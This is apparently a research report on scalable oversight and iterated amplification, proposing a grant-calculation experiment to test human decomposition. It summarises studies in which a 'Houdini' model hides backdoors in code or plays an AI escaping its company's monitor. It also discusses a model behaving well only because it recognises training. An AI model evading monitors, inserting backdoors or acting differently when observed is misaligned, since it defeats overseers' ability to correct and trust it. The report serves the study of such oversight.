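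1. What is f as an ordinary polynomial? 3x³ + x² − 2x.
2. What is its derivative? 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. What is that at x = 1? 9.

The decompositions could come from people or from running the problem generator backwards. Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual way of solving problems gives the most useful decompositions, so experts would need some training. They also suggest a baseline in which an ordinary model learns to write out the same decompositions along with the answers. If this model did as well as one trained with amplification, the benefit would come from the extra information in the decompositions, and the rounds of amplification would be unnecessary.

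The second project trains a model on program traces, which record every procedure a program runs and which procedures each one calls. Traces supply unlimited correct decompositions and let researchers see which step went wrong. Earlier systems had learned to follow traces. One that could call itself generalised perfectly on simple tasks, while another could add 500-digit numbers but not 1,000-digit ones. Unlike this earlier work, the project tests how well a model can distil such a computation into a single call.

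The project on adaptive computation would test the fallback described earlier, in which a model splits a question only when its quick answer seems unreliable. Evans and colleagues would compare this with using a fixed amount of computation on every question, and with simple rules for using more on harder ones.

*Machine Learning Projects on IDA* describes projects that its authors weren't working on themselves, and it leaves the exact objective, dataset and model to whoever takes one on. The school mathematics in one project would be easy for current language models, so that project would now need harder problems or a small model.

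### Measuring what the signal rewards

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight, because a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will usually be right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) instead measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth.

Let p_T be the judge's probability for the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p_F the judge's probability for a wrong answer after the model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

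log p_T − log p_F

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

In a small trial, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared several methods on 100 school-level word problems with one weak judge. They used a version of the score that works out as 2(p_T − p_F), so halving their results gives the average gap between the two probabilities:

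| Method | Average of p_T − p_F |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone, no arguments | 0.62 |
| One argument, no opponent | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Consultancy was again a weak baseline, far worse than giving the judge no arguments. Debate's lead over the judge alone is much smaller than its lead over consultancy, and with 100 questions it is uncertain.

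The models argued for wrong answers because the experimenters told them to, and a model that had learned to mislead might argue differently. The score is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, because one dangerous piece of code that gets through could matter more than many correct verdicts.

The same idea would work for recursive decomposition training. Before training a model, experimenters could check whether the labels or rewards favour the right answer over a tempting wrong one.

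### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as models become more capable. In four games, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

- **Mafia:** five villagers (Guards) try to find out which player is secretly eliminating them (Houdini).
- **Debate:** a judge (Guard) hears two debaters (Houdinis) and picks an answer.
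- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program, and Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

"Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight" rated each model's play as Guard, the overseer, and as Houdini, the model trying to evade oversight, using Elo, the chess rating system. It compared these ratings with the model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. From the trends, it estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than Guard's. The estimates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate.

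Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above chance, though it is far higher than the other games' rates and Elasky and colleagues cite it as the highest. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The estimates also allow for several steps of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed. If Houdini's rating in a game is g points higher than Guard's, Guard wins with probability

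1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

Suppose equally capable models are evenly matched in the game, and each point of general rating adds one point of game rating. Guard, the overseer, then overcomes a 400-point gap 9% of the time in one step. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. Now suppose Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Across the same gap, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. Extra steps help only when the game favours the overseer, and even then too many lower the chance of success.

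Iterated amplification is also a chain in which each model helps to train the next, so it probably needs a similar advantage at every round. But Engels and colleagues didn't run such chains. They multiplied the estimated success rates of single games, assuming the outcomes were independent. They also didn't train a model or split a task, and the Houdinis were instructed to misbehave. The percentages therefore measure how often a Guard would win these games, not how often a trained model would do what people want.

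### What a stronger test needs

None of these designs covers everything that earlier experiments left out. A stronger test would combine the following elements:

| Element | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| People split the tasks | The splits leave out part of the goal or lose context |
| Training never uses the right answers | The method works only when an external reward corrects bad splits |
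| The overseer makes random errors | Errors compound instead of averaging out |
| The overseer makes systematic errors | The model learns a fault and spreads it to harder questions |
| A shortcut works on easy tasks but conflicts with the goal on hard ones | The model has learned the shortcut |
| Tests go deeper than training | The model has learned only the depths it practised |
| Baselines get the same human labour and compute | The gain comes from extra labels or computation |
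| One baseline trains only on easy tasks | Decomposition adds nothing to ordinary generalisation |

A test in which humans split the tasks and the answers are hidden would remove two of the simplifications that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2018. Möhn planned to add overseer errors deliberately, and a good test would add random and systematic errors at the same rate. If the test includes debate, it should also measure whether the critic recognises right answers better than the judge does, because Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic did.

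Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that subanswers can also be wrong together. In their example, ten research papers all suggest that a new AI system is safe. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails only if all ten are. If the errors are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. If the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the risk is about 5%. An overseer can therefore combine the papers badly even when each paper's stated uncertainty is correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on forecasts of related events, where experimenters can later check the combined answer.

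### Training on easy tasks alone

A model trained only on easy tasks is the baseline most likely to make decomposition look unnecessary. People can check those tasks without help, and the model may generalise to harder ones by itself.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models on competition mathematics problems from the lowest three of five difficulty levels, then tested them on 500 problems from all five. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 32.2%, compared with 35.4% when it trained on worked solutions from every level.

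They also trained a reward model on the easy problems and used it to score a smaller model's attempts at hard ones. With this reward, the smaller model reached 34.0%, which was better than the same kind of model did after training on solutions or final answers from all five levels. The reward model scored individual steps of a solution, which is somewhat like decomposition, but they didn't split the hard problems into subquestions. An experiment on decomposition should also have to beat this sort of baseline.

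Training on easy tasks doesn't always carry over so well to harder ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, measured from the results of thousands of models. They fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the models ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

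Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were also poor predictors of how hard a question was for models. Recursion depth could be just as unreliable, so experimenters should check that deeper questions are harder for the model.

A comparison should also use the same training method and the same order of difficulty throughout, because differences in either may affect the results. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with nearly every method, plain fine-tuning being the exception. Models had more trouble when the same procedure appeared in a different form. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents usually did best when they trained on easy tasks before hard ones, rather than on a mixture.

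### A worked design

The design below is this report's own proposal. Nobody has run it, and its times and costs are guesses.

The task is to work out how much a household should get under an invented grant scheme. A program writes each case file, which contains payslips, letters and a rule book that applies only to that file, so a model can't have memorised the rules. The program can also calculate the right amount.

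Each rule depends on two others or on two facts in the documents. For example, a question with two levels of splitting might look like this:

- The grant is the allowance minus the household's contribution.
- The allowance is the basic rate plus a supplement: 600 + 200 = 800.
- The contribution is a share of earnings minus care costs: 350 − 100 = 250.
- The grant is 800 − 250 = 550.

At depth 4, an answer rests on 16 facts and takes 15 calculations. At depth 6, it rests on 64 facts and takes 63 calculations. Asking for an amount instead of a yes or no makes a model unlikely to be right by luck.

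Overseers see one question and the rule that applies to it. They can look up single facts and ask the model subquestions, but they don't see the whole file. Some words have different meanings in different parts of the rule book. "Child" might mean someone under 16 in one part and under 18 in another, so a subquestion that asks only for the number of children may get the wrong answer. This setup tests whether overseers include the context that a subquestion needs.

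Half of the training files also include a caseworker's note suggesting an amount. The note is always right at depths 1 and 2, but wrong half the time in deeper files. The shortcut is to copy the note, which the overseers might also do.

The experiment compares eight ways of training the same small language model:

| Arm | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Human decomposition | Iterated amplification at depths 1–4, using 4,000 single steps by people |
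| Easy only | People's answers at depths 1–2, then the model's own majority answers at depths 3–4 |
| Whole questions | People's answers to complete questions at depths 1–4 |
| Written-out splits | The same 4,000 human steps as text to imitate, without amplification |
| Program decomposition | Iterated amplification with correct splits written by a program |
| Random errors | Program decomposition, with a random amount in 2% of steps |
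| Systematic errors | Program decomposition that always ignores one exception, which applies in 2% of steps |
| Correct answers | The right amounts at depths 1–4 |

At three minutes per step, the 4,000 human steps take 200 hours. The easy-only and whole-question arms also get 200 hours of human work each, and all arms get the same total compute. An arm that needs fewer model calls can use the remaining compute for more training or more votes.

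A pilot should come first. If the model can't reach about 90% at depth 4 with correct answers, it is too small for the task. If the easy-only model also reaches that level, the task is too easy. In either case, the main experiment would show little about decomposition.

The main measure, fixed in advance, is accuracy at depth 4 on files without notes. The other test sets are files at depth 4 with a wrong note and files at depth 6 without notes. The experimenters would also run the complete decomposition tree on some files, using the model that imitates the overseers, to find out whether wrong answers come from the splits or from distillation.

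How many files does each arm need? To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 80% to 85%, this gives about 900 questions per arm. Many existing benchmarks are smaller, including two that Zhang and colleagues used to test their recursive models on new tasks, which have 81 and 794 questions. With 81 questions, accuracy would have to rise from 80% to about 95% to be detected as reliably.

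The formula leaves out differences between training runs. Suppose repeating a run typically changes accuracy by 2 points and each arm has five runs. With 900 files, the chance of detecting the 5-point rise drops from 80% to roughly 63%. With 3,000 files, the chance is about 88%. A program writes and marks the files, so using 3,000 takes little extra work.

These results would count for or against human decomposition:

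| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| It beats easy-only training by at least 5 points, also on files with wrong notes | Decomposition taught the model something that easy tasks didn't |
| It does no better than easy-only training | Ordinary generalisation is enough for this task |
| It does no better than the whole-question arm | Splitting is not a better use of people's time |
| The written-out splits do equally well | The splits contain useful information, but amplification isn't needed |
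| Program decomposition works and human decomposition doesn't | People's splits are the problem |
| The full tree is right and the single call is wrong | Distillation is the problem |
| Accuracy falls much faster at depth 6 than it does after training on correct answers | The method doesn't extend well beyond the depths it practised |

On files with wrong notes, the labels show where the model's shortcut of copying the notes came from. If the labels repeat the errors in the notes, the overseers or the model's subanswers introduced the shortcut. If the labels are right and the model still copies the notes, it carried the shortcut over from the easy files.

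With a 2% error rate, all 15 calculations at depth 4 are right with probability 0.98¹⁵, or 74%. If random errors average out, the arm with random errors should do nearly as well as program decomposition without errors. A score near 74% would mean that the errors compound. In the arm with the systematic fault, a model that learns the fault faithfully should also score about 74%. A much higher score there would mean that the model had somehow corrected its overseer's fault, perhaps by using the exception in the rule book.

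### What it would cost

The human work takes 600 hours, because the written-out splits reuse the steps from human decomposition. At $20 an hour, the minimum pay in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, this work would cost $12,000, not counting training for the overseers. Eight arms with five runs each make 40 training runs. If each run costs $1,000, the total is only about $52,000.

Human oversight experiments of this size already exist. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten fact-checking experiments, each with 256 hours of rating. At the same hourly pay, those 2,560 hours would cost about $51,000.

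Experiments would cost much more on tasks that need experts to mark the answers. If two arms each produce 900 answers, and an expert takes an hour per answer at $100 an hour, marking one comparison costs $180,000. It therefore makes sense to try the cheap version first and drop whatever fails there.

### What no such test could show

Success with grant calculations would not show that people can split a question with no agreed answer, such as which transit system to build. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of task that are closer to such questions. One is work that experts can judge but other people can't, as in sandwiching. The other is research completed after the model's training data ends, whose outcome the experimenters know but the model doesn't. Both still require someone to know the right answer eventually.

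Once models are better than all experts at a task, no one can check their work. Cotra expects that a method that works for several groups of people at different skill levels would probably keep working when models become slightly better than the best of them. This seems reasonable, but it is much less certain that the method would keep working when models become far better.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is in training, and cause harm later. Cotra acknowledges that sandwiching isn't designed to detect this, but hopes that milder cases will appear first and that researchers can study them. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A model that did neither could pass every test in the grant experiment.
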